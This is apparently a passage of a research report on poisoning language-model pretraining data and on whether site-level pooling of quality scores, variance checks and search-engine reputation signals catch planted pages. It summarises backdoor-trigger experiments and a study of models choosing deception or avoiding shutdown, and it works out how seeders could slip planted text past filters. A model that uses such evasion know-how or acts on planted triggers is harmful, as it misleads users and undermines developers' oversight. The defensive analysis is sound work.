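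The team then ran a quality classifier from Nvidia over the planted texts, and it rated every one as low quality. They also measured the texts' perplexity and concluded that a perplexity filter would remove them. They report a value of 8.6, which is high only if it is a logarithm, in which case the perplexity is about 5,400. They did not report how many ordinary pages the classifier would also rate as low quality, so it is unclear how much legitimate text a filter based on it would remove.

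Here only the page score helps catch the jumbled text, and pooling can only weaken its effect. With the settings from the earlier examples, jumbled text that scores 0.10 would pass on any site averaging 0.82 or more.

Graf and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested rewriting, a cleaning step in which a language model paraphrases each web page in the style of an encyclopaedia. They planted several kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had a model rewrite the pages. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of pages. Trigger phrases meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent, but the harmful answers survived in 70 per cent. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65 per cent. The model cleaned up the form of the text but mostly kept its meaning, including false claims.

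### Text that is wrong and scores well

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied text and code that opponents of AI companies already serve to crawlers. It focused on Poison Fountain, a service that generates documents with deliberate errors. Website operators can forward a crawler's requests to the service, and the crawler then receives these documents under the operator's own address.

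The team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people check a random sample of 322 for false facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. They found defects in 66.5 per cent of the code documents and 69.6 per cent of the text documents. The checkers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

They then ran the code through the filters behind StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters passed 93.6 per cent of the service's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the documents people had checked, 66.5 per cent were defective before filtering and 65.2 per cent after, so passing the filter was almost no evidence that the code worked. These are filters for code, and the comparison assumes that someone uploads the service's code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 was trained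 on repositories, not web pages.

For web text, the results varied with the set of filters. The table gives the share that survived each of three complete pipelines. All three keep only English, but only 28.1 per cent of the raw pages were in English. The last column is therefore an estimate, made by dividing the surviving share by 0.281 for a fairer comparison.

| Pipeline | Service's text | Raw Common Crawl pages | Raw pages in English (estimate) |
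|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 54% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 31% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

On this estimate, the service's text did worse than ordinary English pages in all three pipelines, and much worse in two. Most of the removals came from a single rule about the form of the text, which removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the filters were not catching the errors in the service's text.

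Page scores alone wrongly rated the service's text above other web text. The *DataComp-LM* classifier put 42.6 per cent of the service's text above its threshold for keeping a page, against 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl. A classifier trained on FineWeb's ratings of educational value gave the service's text an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for text that had already passed FineWeb's filters. The service's text also scored better on perplexity, with a median of 31 against 42 for FineWeb text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the educational classifier scored it well because most of it reads like technical documentation.

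If a site contained only the service's text, about 43 per cent of its pages would score above the *DataComp-LM* threshold, nearly four times the share among ordinary English pages. By that measure it would be one of the better sites in the crawl, and pooling would raise the scores of its weaker pages. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from the page scores if the sample is typical.

Pooling would probably have helped in one case from the same study. Some operators run tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One such maze used a Markov generator, which picks each word according to the few words before it, so phrases sound right but passages make no sense. Common Crawl had archived 34 of its pages in one crawl, and the team found only one of them in FineWeb's released corpus. That matches the 3 per cent survival rate the team measured when it ran archived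 pages from the maze through FineWeb's filters. A rule that pooled the results for the whole group would have dropped all 34 pages, because 33 failed and one passed by chance.

The maze and Poison Fountain both produce text that is worthless as information, but their text reads differently. A site's pooled score helps against the maze because most of the maze's pages score poorly, and it hurts with Poison Fountain because many of those pages score well.

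Replacing a small classifier with a large language model might narrow this gap, but perhaps not by much. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same checklist as the human checkers, and the models' agreement with the humans ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57. Detecting a false sentence in good prose requires knowledge of the subject or a lookup, and a filter that has to process billions of pages uses neither.

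### How much planted text it takes

A filter that misses only a few planted pages can still let through enough to give a model a hidden trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. This worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

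Souly and colleagues found that the success of planted text depended on the number of planted examples rather than their percentage of the corpus. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that a seeder needs a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to influence. A larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the planted text, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem to cancel out. Success also depended on the number of planted examples in a smaller experiment, where they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

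The figure of 250 comes from planted documents that no filter had screened. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Quality classifiers and rewriting remove this kind of text well, but the team put it straight into the training data. They also did not test whether the trigger survives the safety training that companies give models before release. When they kept training a model with the German trigger on clean text, the effect slowly weakened.

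A trigger may also be easier to teach than a belief. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts it, whereas a claim about Boeing competes with all the other text about Boeing. This could explain why 250 documents were enough to teach a trigger, while instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the comment experiment, which used the equivalent of thousands of comments. No experiment has compared the two directly.

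Changing a model's general behavior has so far taken far more text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, then gave them thousands of scenarios with a choice between an action that fit what the developers wanted and one that did not, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

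| Training data | Unwanted choices, questions the added text covered | Unwanted choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added text made up about 1 per cent of the tokens, or 5.5 billion, roughly 13,000 times as much as the 250 documents in the trigger experiment. The stories of bad behaviour raised the rate of unwanted actions by only six points, and not at all on questions they did not cover. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to new questions. After instruction tuning, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the unwanted action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.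 The model trained on bad stories also chose it less often than the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about a tenth as much text when they added it near the end of pretraining. They leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for much larger models. They did only one training run per condition, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

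A quality classifier would probably score the two sets of stories about the same, because both took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction. Yet one set made the models worse and the other made them much better. Removing ordinary, unplanted writing about AI changed the results by 14 points, more than the deliberately bad stories did.

### What a site's average would register

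Planted pages can shift a site's average only if there are enough of them and they score differently from the rest. In the table, the 250 documents from the trigger experiment are each assigned a page score of 0.30 and placed on sites whose ordinary pages all score 0.80. The last column shows the planted pages' blended score with a smoothing weight of 0.7, and the cut-off is 0.60.

| Where the 250 pages are | Planted share of the site | Site mean (0.80 before) | Planted page's blended score |
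|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 100 ordinary pages | 71% | 0.44 | 0.40, dropped |
| One site with 1,000 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.58, dropped |
| One site with 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.79 | 0.64, kept |
| One site with 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.65, kept |
| 250 sites with 100 each | 1% | 0.80 | 0.65, kept |

Pooling filters out the planted pages only on the two smaller single sites, where their page scores alone would have done so anyway. On a single site with more than 1,500 ordinary pages, or when spread thinly over many sites, the planted pages benefit from the scores of the ordinary pages around them.

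A builder could detect the drop of about 0.01 on the site with 10,000 pages only by comparing the site's average with its own average from an earlier crawl. If page scores are spread as in the earlier examples, the average of that many pages is accurate to about 0.002, so a drop of 0.01 would stand out. The drop would not be noticeable in a comparison with other sites, because the averages of different sites commonly vary by 0.18.

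A builder who relies on a sample would notice even less. On the site with 10,000 ordinary pages, a random sample of five pages, the number Ostendorff had for a typical host, would include a planted page only 12 per cent of the time. When it did, the sample's average would fall by 0.10, little more than the error of any five-page average.

Planted comments would lower the site's average even less. If 250 of its 10,000 pages each lost 0.02 to a comment, the average would fall by 0.0005.

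### Tests of source trust

No published experiment appears to have tested how pooling page scores by site affects planted text in pretraining data. The experiments that planted text scored each document separately. The effects of pooling described in this section are therefore inferred from page scores and arithmetic.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes the closest experiment, which tested an AI agent's memory rather than pretraining data. The memory is a collection of notes that the agent searches when it answers questions. When the researchers added 360 invented notes, 1.2 per cent of the total, the agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A screening step that caught 83 per cent of notes with hidden instructions rejected none of the 360, because they contained no instructions and read like ordinary notes.

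The researchers then ranked notes partly by how far they trusted the source. With a weight of 0.15 on trust, accuracy was 0.317, no real improvement. With a weight of 0.35, accuracy rose to 0.475, and the share of questions for which an invented note ranked first fell from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. On another collection, the same method raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, even though about 94 per cent of the notes from untrusted sources were harmless.

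So a record of the source can help where reading the text fails, if it is given enough weight. But the trust labels in this experiment reflected where each note came from. If they had instead been averages of each source's screening results, as a site score is an average of page scores, the invented notes would have counted in their sources' favour, because the screen passed all of them.

*AuthRank* (2025) proposes such an independent source score for collections of reports on computer attacks, which language models search for answers. Newly reported threats are hard to verify, and attackers can imitate the style of genuine reports, so the method rates sources with a version of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. Like the agent's memory, these collections are used for search rather than pretraining.

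Planted text is harder to defend against on the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare with and no curator who could spot a malicious edit, and calls any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". One alternative it raises is to accept content only if it appears on many websites. Someone planting text would then need more sites, but the rule would also discard a true fact that only one specialist has published.

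The simulation by Graf and colleagues could serve as the marked-page test proposed earlier if it also gave every host a site score. However, its sample of two hundred archive files is only about 0.2 per cent of a crawl, so most hosts would have too few pages for a meaningful average. The team would have to collect all the archived pages of fewer hosts instead.

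## The spread of scores within a site as a warning sign

Planted pages hardly move the average score of a large site, but they can change how widely its scores spread around that average. Adding pages that score far below the others widens the spread, and filling a site with pages generated by one program may narrow it. A site whose scores vary much more or much less than those of similar sites may deserve a closer look. This check catches planted pages only when there are many of them and they score differently from the rest.

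### How seeded pages widen the spread

Start with a site whose page scores have variance V. Now let a share p of its pages be seeded, and let the seeded pages score d lower on average while varying among themselves as much as the others do. The site's mean falls by p·d. The ordinary pages now average p·d above the new mean, and the seeded pages average (1 − p)·d below it. Squaring those two distances and weighting each by its share of the pages gives the increase in variance:

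(1 − p)·(p·d)² + p·((1 − p)·d)² = p(1 − p)d²

The site's variance therefore rises from V to V + p(1 − p)d².

The table applies this to a site with 200 pages, a standard deviation of 0.15 and seeded pages that score 0.5 lower than the rest. The last column shows how far each result is beyond what chance would ordinarily produce, given that a standard deviation estimated from 200 pages has a standard error of about 0.0075.

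| Seeded pages | Standard deviation of the site's scores | Rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | – |
| 2 (1%) | 0.158 | 1 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.185 | 5 |
| 28 (14%) | 0.229 | 11 |
| 60 (30%) | 0.274 | 16 |

Two seeded pages raise the spread to about one standard error above normal, a level that roughly one in seven honest sites would reach by chance. With 60 seeded pages, the increase is obvious.

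The middle rows matter most to a builder who pools page scores. In the earlier example of delayed seeding, where L was 0.7 and the cut-off 0.60, a site averaging 0.80 could add clumsy pages scoring 0.30 until they made up about 14 per cent of the total, and its average would still be high enough for all of them to pass. At that share the spread is eleven standard errors too wide, so a builder who checks it can catch seeding that doesn't show up in the average. The same check would also catch a site that keeps repeating 43 ordinary pages and seven seeded ones to stay within the limits of a 50-page window.

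Because the formula squares d, seeded pages that score above their neighbours widen the spread as much as pages that score below them by the same amount. Fluent advertising on a neglected forum would therefore show up if there were enough of it. But if seeded pages score only 0.1 lower than the rest, even 60 of them raise the standard deviation from 0.150 to just 0.157, which is within one standard error. If they score the same as the rest and vary as much, the formula gives no increase for any number of pages.

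Fluent pages might still be detectable if their scores are unusually similar. If one language model wrote 60 of the 200 pages, and those pages had the same mean score as the others but a standard deviation of only 0.05, the site's standard deviation would fall to 0.128, about three standard errors below normal. With only two such pages, the drop would be too small to notice.

### Spam hosts with too little variation

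Search engines dealt with overly uniform sites more than twenty years ago, when spammers were filling the web with machine-generated pages meant only to rank well in search results and send visitors elsewhere. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) argued that such pages differ from the rest of the web in measurable ways, and that outliers on these measures are very likely to be spam.

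The three Microsoft researchers used two large collections of pages. According to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a summary of their work, the first came from 150 million addresses that they downloaded repeatedly between November 2002 and February 2003. The second held 429 million pages from the summer of 2002. They checked 751 pages from the first collection by hand and found that 61 were spam (8.1 per cent). Of the 535 pages they checked from the second, 37 were spam (6.9 per cent).

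Manasse, Fetterly and Najork measured the number of words on each page. *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, by Spirin and Han, reports that most spam pages on the same host had very low variance in word count. The researchers' 2006 patent application, *Content evaluation*, explains the low variance as a sign of a template, which a program fills with different keywords to make each page. If a 300-word template has three gaps and each takes a phrase of one to three words, every page has between 303 and 309 words. The proposed rule allows for these small differences by looking for variance near zero, not exactly zero. An ordinary site has pages of forty words and pages of four thousand.

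Another measure was how much a host's pages changed from week to week, since some spam servers produced new text for every visitor. Spirin and Han report a 97.2 per cent success rate for detecting the most volatile spam hosts with this measure alone.

None of these studies tested low variance in page scores, which is not the same as low variance in word count. Many honest sites also use templates, including dictionaries, shop catalogues and probably the weather services that ranked high in Thrush and colleagues' experiments. According to the patent application, some outliers are valid sites, such as online communities, which may have thousands of host names at one numeric internet address, just as spam networks do. Templates were also an easy way to write pages in 2002, but a seeder with a language model can now vary the length and style of every page with almost no extra effort.

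### Borrowing evidence from linked hosts

Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006), in *Know your Neighbors*, also measured the variation within a host, but as one of many features. They used a crawl of British websites in which volunteers had labelled thousands of hosts as normal or spam. For each page they computed 24 features of its text, such as its length and how far a compression program could shrink it. They described each host by the features of its home page, the features of its best-linked page, and the average and variance of each feature over all its pages. They added 140 measures of how hosts link to each other and trained a set of decision trees on all of these features.

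Next they smoothed the predictions over related hosts, much as a corpus builder might smooth page scores over a site. The table shows their results. The F-measure combines the share of spam that the system catches with the share of its spam labels that are correct, and a perfect system scores 1.

| Smoothing method | Spam hosts caught | Honest hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
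| None | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Give every host in a tightly linked cluster the same verdict, if the cluster's average is clear enough | 76.9% | 5.0% | 0.728 |
| Pass predictions along links (best version) | 75.0% | 4.3% | 0.733 |
| Give the classifier the average prediction for linked hosts and retrain it | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.750 |
| Repeat the previous step once | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

Retraining caught more spam, but the published figures imply that its spam verdicts were no more reliable, since about two in three were correct both before smoothing and after the second round of retraining.

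Giving a whole cluster one label, which is like keeping or dropping a whole site, helped least. Retraining worked better, probably because the classifier could learn from labelled examples how much weight to give a host's neighbours, and when. A corpus builder has no large collection of labelled seeded pages from which to learn a smoothing weight this way.

The method worked because spam hosts were linked to mostly by other spam hosts. For more than 85 per cent of spam hosts, over 70 per cent of the labelled hosts linking to them were also spam, while for more than three quarters of honest hosts the share was below 20 per cent. Spammers link their sites together to raise their search rankings, and those links made the spam easier to detect.

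Seeding does not depend on that trick. A planted comment on the museum's site has legitimate neighbouring pages, and smoothing its score with theirs makes it look better. A seeder who builds a network of new sites is easier to detect, because Common Crawl favours well-linked addresses and the quickest way to get links is to have the sites link to each other.

Castillo and colleagues also found that spam had become harder to recognise from its text. Their classifier had an F-measure of 0.683 using text features alone, while Fetterly's group had reached 0.877 with essentially the same technique on another collection. Average word length had separated spam from non-spam pages well in that earlier collection, but its distribution was almost identical for both kinds of page in the British data. Although the difference may come from the choice of sites, it is a reason not to assume that a detector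 still performs as well as it once did.

### Honest sites with a wide spread

The museum with four good articles and six thin practical pages is honest, but its page scores have a standard deviation of 0.27, the same as on the 200-page site where 30 per cent of the pages are seeded.

Many other honest sites have a wide spread of scores. A forum has posts by both experts and beginners, and an archive may hold both essays and scanned lists of names. Ostendorff found that the best-connected hosts on the web contain a mix of high- and low-quality pages, so size and prominence don't make a site uniform in quality.

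Language can have as large an effect as any of these. If half of a site's pages are in English and half are not, the *DataComp-LM* classifier's language gap alone gives the page scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. Separate figures for each language solve this problem for both the spread and the mean.

The scale of the scores also distorts the comparison. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a site with mean m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m). A standard deviation of 0.15 gives 9 per cent of the maximum variance on a site that averages 0.50, which is unremarkable, but 47 per cent on a site that averages 0.95, which is very strange. Dividing each site's variance by m(1 − m) makes sites with different means comparable.

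The adjustment weakens the signal, because seeded pages also change the mean. When 30 per cent of the example site is seeded, its variance more than triples, but its mean falls from 0.80 to 0.65, where more variance is possible, so the adjusted figure rises only by a factor of 2.3. Dividing by the spread that is normal for honest sites with the same median would weaken the signal less, since a few low scores hardly move the median.

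To account for the other causes, a builder could group sites by type and number of pages, so that forums are compared with forums, and flag only the sites with the most unusual spread in each group. But a seeder could then hide on a forum, where clumsy pages stand out much less than on a well-edited news site.

### False alarms over half a million hosts

A handful of pages gives a very poor estimate of a site's spread. Even if scores follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 0.15, an honest host with five pages will have a measured standard deviation of 0.27 or more about one time in a hundred. The typical host in Ostendorff's sample had only slightly more than five pages, so a rule that flagged every host whose spread was as wide as the heavily seeded site's would flag thousands of honest ones by chance.

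His sample contains 532,628 hosts. Even if a detector flagged half of the seeded hosts and only 1 per cent of the others, how useful its flags are would depend on how common seeding is.

| Share of hosts with seeded pages | Seeded hosts flagged | Honest hosts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 21,305 | 4,900 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 266 | 5,321 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 27 | 5,326 | 0.5% |

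The first row roughly matches the share of spam that Fetterly's team found among web pages in 2002 and 2003. Outlier detection worked well for search engines partly because spam was so common. Nobody knows how many sites carry text planted to influence models, but if the share is nearer to one in a thousand, about 19 out of 20 flagged sites will be honest. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic, because Castillo and colleagues' best system, which had 236 features and was trained on labelled examples, wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of honest hosts.

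The volunteers in the British study spent about five minutes on each host. At that pace, checking some 5,300 flagged hosts by hand would take about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks. Checking the flagged hosts among the 5.65 million in Ostendorff's full-crawl analysis would take one person more than two years. Five minutes is also too short to find one false statement in good prose, though it is enough to recognise a page of keywords.

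Automatic deletion would be worse, since it would throw away thousands of honest sites to remove a few hundred seeded ones. A milder response is to stop pooling on flagged sites and judge each page on its own score. The clumsy pages on a seeded site then lose the boost from the site's average and fail. An honest site flagged by mistake loses only the same boost to its weaker pages, so many false alarms are acceptable.

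### Signals that use more than the spread

Sites with very different distributions of scores can have the same standard deviation. For instance, scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.95 have a standard deviation of 0.274, the same as that of the site with 60 seeded pages. The even spread might come from a forum, while the seeded site has one cluster of scores around 0.80 and another around 0.30. A builder could easily tell the two apart by plotting the scores.

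Looking for two peaks works only if a site has many seeded pages and their scores are far from those of its other pages. Two equal groups with bell-shaped scores form separate peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, which is 0.30 in this example, and unequal groups need a wider gap. With 28 seeded pages out of 200, the second peak barely rises above the dip beside it, even though the total spread is already eleven standard errors too wide. A legitimate site can also have two peaks, as the museum does, with one for its articles and another for its practical pages.

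Comparing a site with its own past avoids much of this trouble, because the earlier pages share its subject, language and type. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, 40 of them new since the last crawl, and 20 of the new pages are seeded and score 0.30 instead of the usual 0.80. The standard deviation over the whole site rises only from 0.150 to 0.166, which is unlikely to stand out among sites of the same kind. But the new pages average 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the old ones, and the average of 40 pages would normally vary by only about 0.024. Change over time is therefore a much better detector of delayed seeding than the spread at one moment. It would also flag an expired domain that a new owner has begun to fill with other text, even if the owner is honest.

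In practice the comparison is less reliable, because a page that is new to the archive may have been on the web for years. A builder would need other evidence of its age, such as a date in its URL.

The same comparison works between parts of a site. Suppose the 1,000-page site has twenty sections of 50 pages and somebody seeds all of one section. Only 5 per cent of the site's pages have changed, but that section averages 0.30 and the other nineteen average 0.80. Web addresses often show which section a page belongs to, as DeepSeek's team found when they looked for the parts of sites that held mathematics. Legitimate sections also differ in score, so a legal notice or a list of product codes would raise a false alarm. A seeder can also avoid detection by scattering pages across all the sections.

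To detect planted comments, Graf and colleagues propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating the page as higher risk if new user-submitted text has appeared. They have not tested the idea. The approach makes sense because a comment can be new even when the article is ten years old and the page's score has barely changed. But healthy discussion pages also gain new comments, so the rule on its own would flag nearly every active forum. It would also miss any comment posted before the first crawl.

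Repeated wording is another signal. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes many spam pages from a handful of web servers in Germany. A program assembled the pages on the fly from grammatical German sentences, so a classifier that averages word values would probably have detected little wrong with them.

But the program drew every page from the same large collection of sentences, so the same phrases were bound to recur. Spirin and Han describe how the team computed a fingerprint for every short run of words and ranked the runs by the number of pages they appeared on. From about 36th place, the team found phrases that pointed to machine-generated text. Removing near-copies of whole pages, as corpus builders do, would miss these pages if each combined the sentences differently.

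Wording can also expose a page that scores just like its neighbours. Spirin and Han report a method for catching spam comments on blogs that compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It adds up, over all words w,

p₁(w) × ln(p₁(w) / p₂(w))

where p₁ and p₂ are the word's share of the first and second text. The total is zero if the two texts use every word equally often, and it grows as they diverge. If "casino" makes up one word in 50 on a page and one in 10,000 on the rest of its site, that word alone adds 0.02 × ln(200), or about 0.11. The method needs no labelled examples, and a builder could use it to compare each page with the rest of its site, or each comment with the article above it. It would be unreliable for comments, though, because 38 words say very little about how often a writer uses any particular word.

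The warning sign also depends on the seeder choosing an unsuitable site. Someone who wants models to prefer Citroën to Renault has good reason to post on a motoring forum, where other people already compare the two in similar words and at similar length. If the post is as well written as the others, its score, subject and vocabulary all match the site's. The only one of these signals left is repetition across many forums, which a seeder can remove by having a language model word each post differently.

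## What search engines and investigators have seen on the live web

Corpus builders have hardly begun to pool page scores by site, but Google has let the quality of a whole site affect the ranking of its pages since at least 2011. A high ranking is worth money, so publishers and spammers have had a strong incentive to exploit this, and Google has had to keep changing its rules. Researchers have also studied sites where someone planted pages among the ordinary ones.

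Search ranking is an imperfect guide to corpus filtering. A search engine ranks pages separately for each query, so a page from a site with a poor record ranks lower but stays in the index and can still come first for an unusual query. A corpus filter usually keeps a page or drops it for good. Search companies also get clicks and complaints from their users, while corpus builders may learn of a mistake only after training a model, if at all.

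### Weak pages and the rest of their site

In the late 2000s, Google was struggling with content farms, companies that produced cheap articles in bulk to catch search traffic. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who started a team to work on page quality, recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and had them write thousands on each topic. His account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes released as an exhibit in the department's antitrust case against Google. Pandu Nayak described the same episode in a second exhibit, the department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). He said that one of Google's signals judged a document partly by how many others linked to it, and that advertisers built large sites of useless text to appear in search results and show ads.

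In early 2011, Google released Panda, a change to its ranking algorithm that lowered the rankings of low-quality content. In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), published that May, Google told site owners that weak content on some parts of a website could affect the rankings of the whole site, and advised them to remove weak pages, merge or improve them, or move them to a different domain.

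Moving pages changes a site's average without improving any text. The museum in the earlier examples has four articles averaging 0.925 and six thin practical pages, for a mean of 0.60. If it moves the six thin pages to another domain, its main site's average rises to 0.925. An owner who knows that a builder pools scores could do the same, as could a seeder who wants a site with no low-scoring pages.

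The guidance includes 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves when they designed the algorithms. Some are about a single page, such as whether an article has spelling or factual errors, and others are about the whole site, such as whether you would trust it with your credit card number. A fastText classifier can directly measure almost none of these qualities.

Google did not disclose the signals Panda used, because it did not want people to game its results. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Panda used an average, a share of weak pages or something else, or how many good pages it pushed down by mistake. Its effect was also hard to measure from outside, because Google had made more than a dozen further changes since Panda. Google said that some site owners had wrongly blamed Panda for ranking changes.

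### The helpful content signal

Google made Panda part of its core ranking systems in 2015. In August 2022 it announced another site-wide signal, aimed at pages written mainly to attract search traffic. The signal used a machine-learning classifier that ran continuously to find content of little value (Google, 2022). If a site had a relatively high amount of such content, even its helpful pages became less likely to rank well.

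The effect was stronger for sites with more unhelpful content, but a good page on a poor site could still rank well if it did well on other signals. In a blended score, this corresponds to a site weight below 1.

Google described a penalty for poor sites but no bonus for good ones, so the signal resembled the rule that a site score may lower a page's score but never raise it. Because ranking is relative, a page on an unpenalised site still benefits when its rivals are penalised. But if this were the only site signal, a spammer would gain nothing by moving from a new, unpenalised site to a famous one.

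A site that removed its unhelpful pages could stay affected by the signal for months, until the classifier had determined that they had not come back. With a sliding window of recent pages, a site would instead regain its standing as soon as it had published enough good ones. The delay makes it harder for sites to alternate between good and bad pages, but it also prolongs the penalty for honest sites that have improved.

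In March 2024 Google merged this signal into its core ranking systems too. Google now says in its guide to those systems that they work on individual pages, with site-wide signals contributing. Neither good nor poor site-wide signals determine how every page on a site ranks. Google has not published the weights.

Google also describes several rules in the guide that use facts about a site other than the quality of its text. If it receives many valid copyright complaints about a site, it can demote the site's other content, and it does something similar for defamation and counterfeit goods. These rules depend on confirmed misconduct, which a quality classifier cannot detect. A corpus builder could apply the idea by counting a confirmed seeded page against every other page on its site, but someone would first have to find a seeded page.

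Another rule generally limits any one site to two listings among the top results, however good its record. A corpus builder could similarly cap the number of pages per site. With a cap of 20, a seeder who needed 250 documents would have to use at least 13 sites. The cap would also exclude most of a large encyclopaedia, so a builder would probably have to exempt some sites by hand.

Google also limits the credit a page gets when its domain name exactly matches a search, such as a name made of the words "best places to eat lunch". This addresses a weakness similar to one Gao and colleagues found, in which invented host names that sounded like reference works slightly improved a model's answers.

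### How much of the quality score belongs to the site

The two antitrust exhibits partly describe how Google measures quality, and both mention a score called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Nayak defined it as Google's measure of the quality of a document. Kim also called it page quality, or trustworthiness, but said it was "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query". The two descriptions are compatible if a page inherits most of its quality score from its site. The public version of the notes omits Kim's explanation of what Q* is about, so it doesn't confirm whether this is how the score works.

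Kim said that PageRank, Google's original link-based measure, feeds into the quality score, and described it as a signal of how far a page is from a known good source. Engineers build most of their signals from data such as page content, users' clicks and the ratings of human judges, then fit a curve and set the thresholds by hand so that they can find and repair a signal that breaks. A site score made only from a text classifier's output has no evidence from links, clicks or human ratings, so it can't correct a mistake that the classifier makes on every page of a site.

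As an exception, Kim said Google may favour a more technical site over a good general one when a query seems to call for narrow technical information. A corpus builder could likewise rate a newspaper separately for each topic, so that a strong record in news wouldn't raise the score of its medical pages. That would help against a seeder who puts medical claims on a news site, provided the site has enough medical pages to judge.

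Kim argued that competitors who saw Google's logs of searches and clicks could work out a site's authority score, because it hardly changes from one query to the next. Google had a reason to stress this point, since it was resisting proposals to make it share such data. But the reasoning applies more strongly to an openly published corpus, because anyone can compare its pages with those in Common Crawl and calculate what share of each site passed the filter. A seeder could then choose the sites with the highest shares.

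These are notes of two conversations, with many passages missing. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, cautions that statements in documents from this case may not describe what Google Search does now.

### Renting another site's reputation

Google also uses a site's reputation to raise pages, as it explained in *Annex 1* (2026), a filing of 25 February 2026 to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It applies a site's reputation to every page on the site, including new ones, because it expects any page on a generally good site to be good. All else being equal, the same text ranks higher on a site with a stronger reputation.

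The statistical model of pooling rests on the same reasoning, which fails when someone can pay to place a page on the site. Companies that run coupon or product comparison pages have made deals with news publishers to host those pages, usually in a section or subdomain of the publisher's site. In Google's example, a grocery site places its content on an unrelated site with a good reputation. The hosted content then outranks a rival grocery site that has only its own reputation.

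In 2019, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, said that paying for a place on another site amounted to buying ranking signals and differed little from buying links. According to Google's filing, a co-founder of The Savings Group, which supplies coupon pages to publishers, said publicly that it helped them earn passive income from "the domain authority they already had". Google says it received more than 1,000 user complaints about such pages before March 2024.

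That month Google announced a policy against what it calls site reputation abuse, along with rules on the abuse of expired domains and on mass-produced content. It began enforcing the site reputation policy in May 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). Google's examples of such abuse include an education site with reviews of payday loans and a medical site with a ranking of casinos.

Google tightened its site reputation abuse policy in November 2024. The policy covers any third-party pages published on a site to take advantage of its ranking signals. Some publishers supervised such pages or part-owned the companies behind them, but Google said in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that the content is still third-party, however involved the host is.

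Google's rule depends on why a page is on the site. Google counts freelance articles and users' posts as third-party content, but they break the rule only if they are an attempt to exploit the host's ranking. A quality classifier has no information about why a page was published. When enforcement began, Google's staff reviewed cases by hand, and according to PPC Land, Google said later in 2024 that the policy was still not part of its ranking algorithm. A corpus builder with billions of pages could review only the largest sites this way.

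### Scoring a section as its own site

Google also uses software to recognise when a section of a site is independent of the main content or "starkly different" from it. Google then treats that section as a standalone site, so it no longer benefits from the main site's reputation. Google says this is not a penalty and does not mean the section has broken any rule.

A corpus builder could also score a section separately from the rest of its site. Suppose a newspaper has 950 articles that score 0.80 and a section of 50 coupon pages that score 0.30. The smoothing weight L is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.60, as before. The mean over the whole site is 0.775, so a coupon page gets a blended score of 0.7 × 0.775 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.63, and passes. If the builder scores the section separately, its mean is 0.30, so every coupon page gets a blended score of 0.30 and fails.

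The table compares this with a penalty of 0.30 (an arbitrary figure) that a person applies to a section after judging that it exists to benefit from the site's reputation. The last column covers a hosted section as well written as the newspaper.

| Treatment of the hosted section | Hosted pages scoring 0.30 | Hosted pages scoring 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
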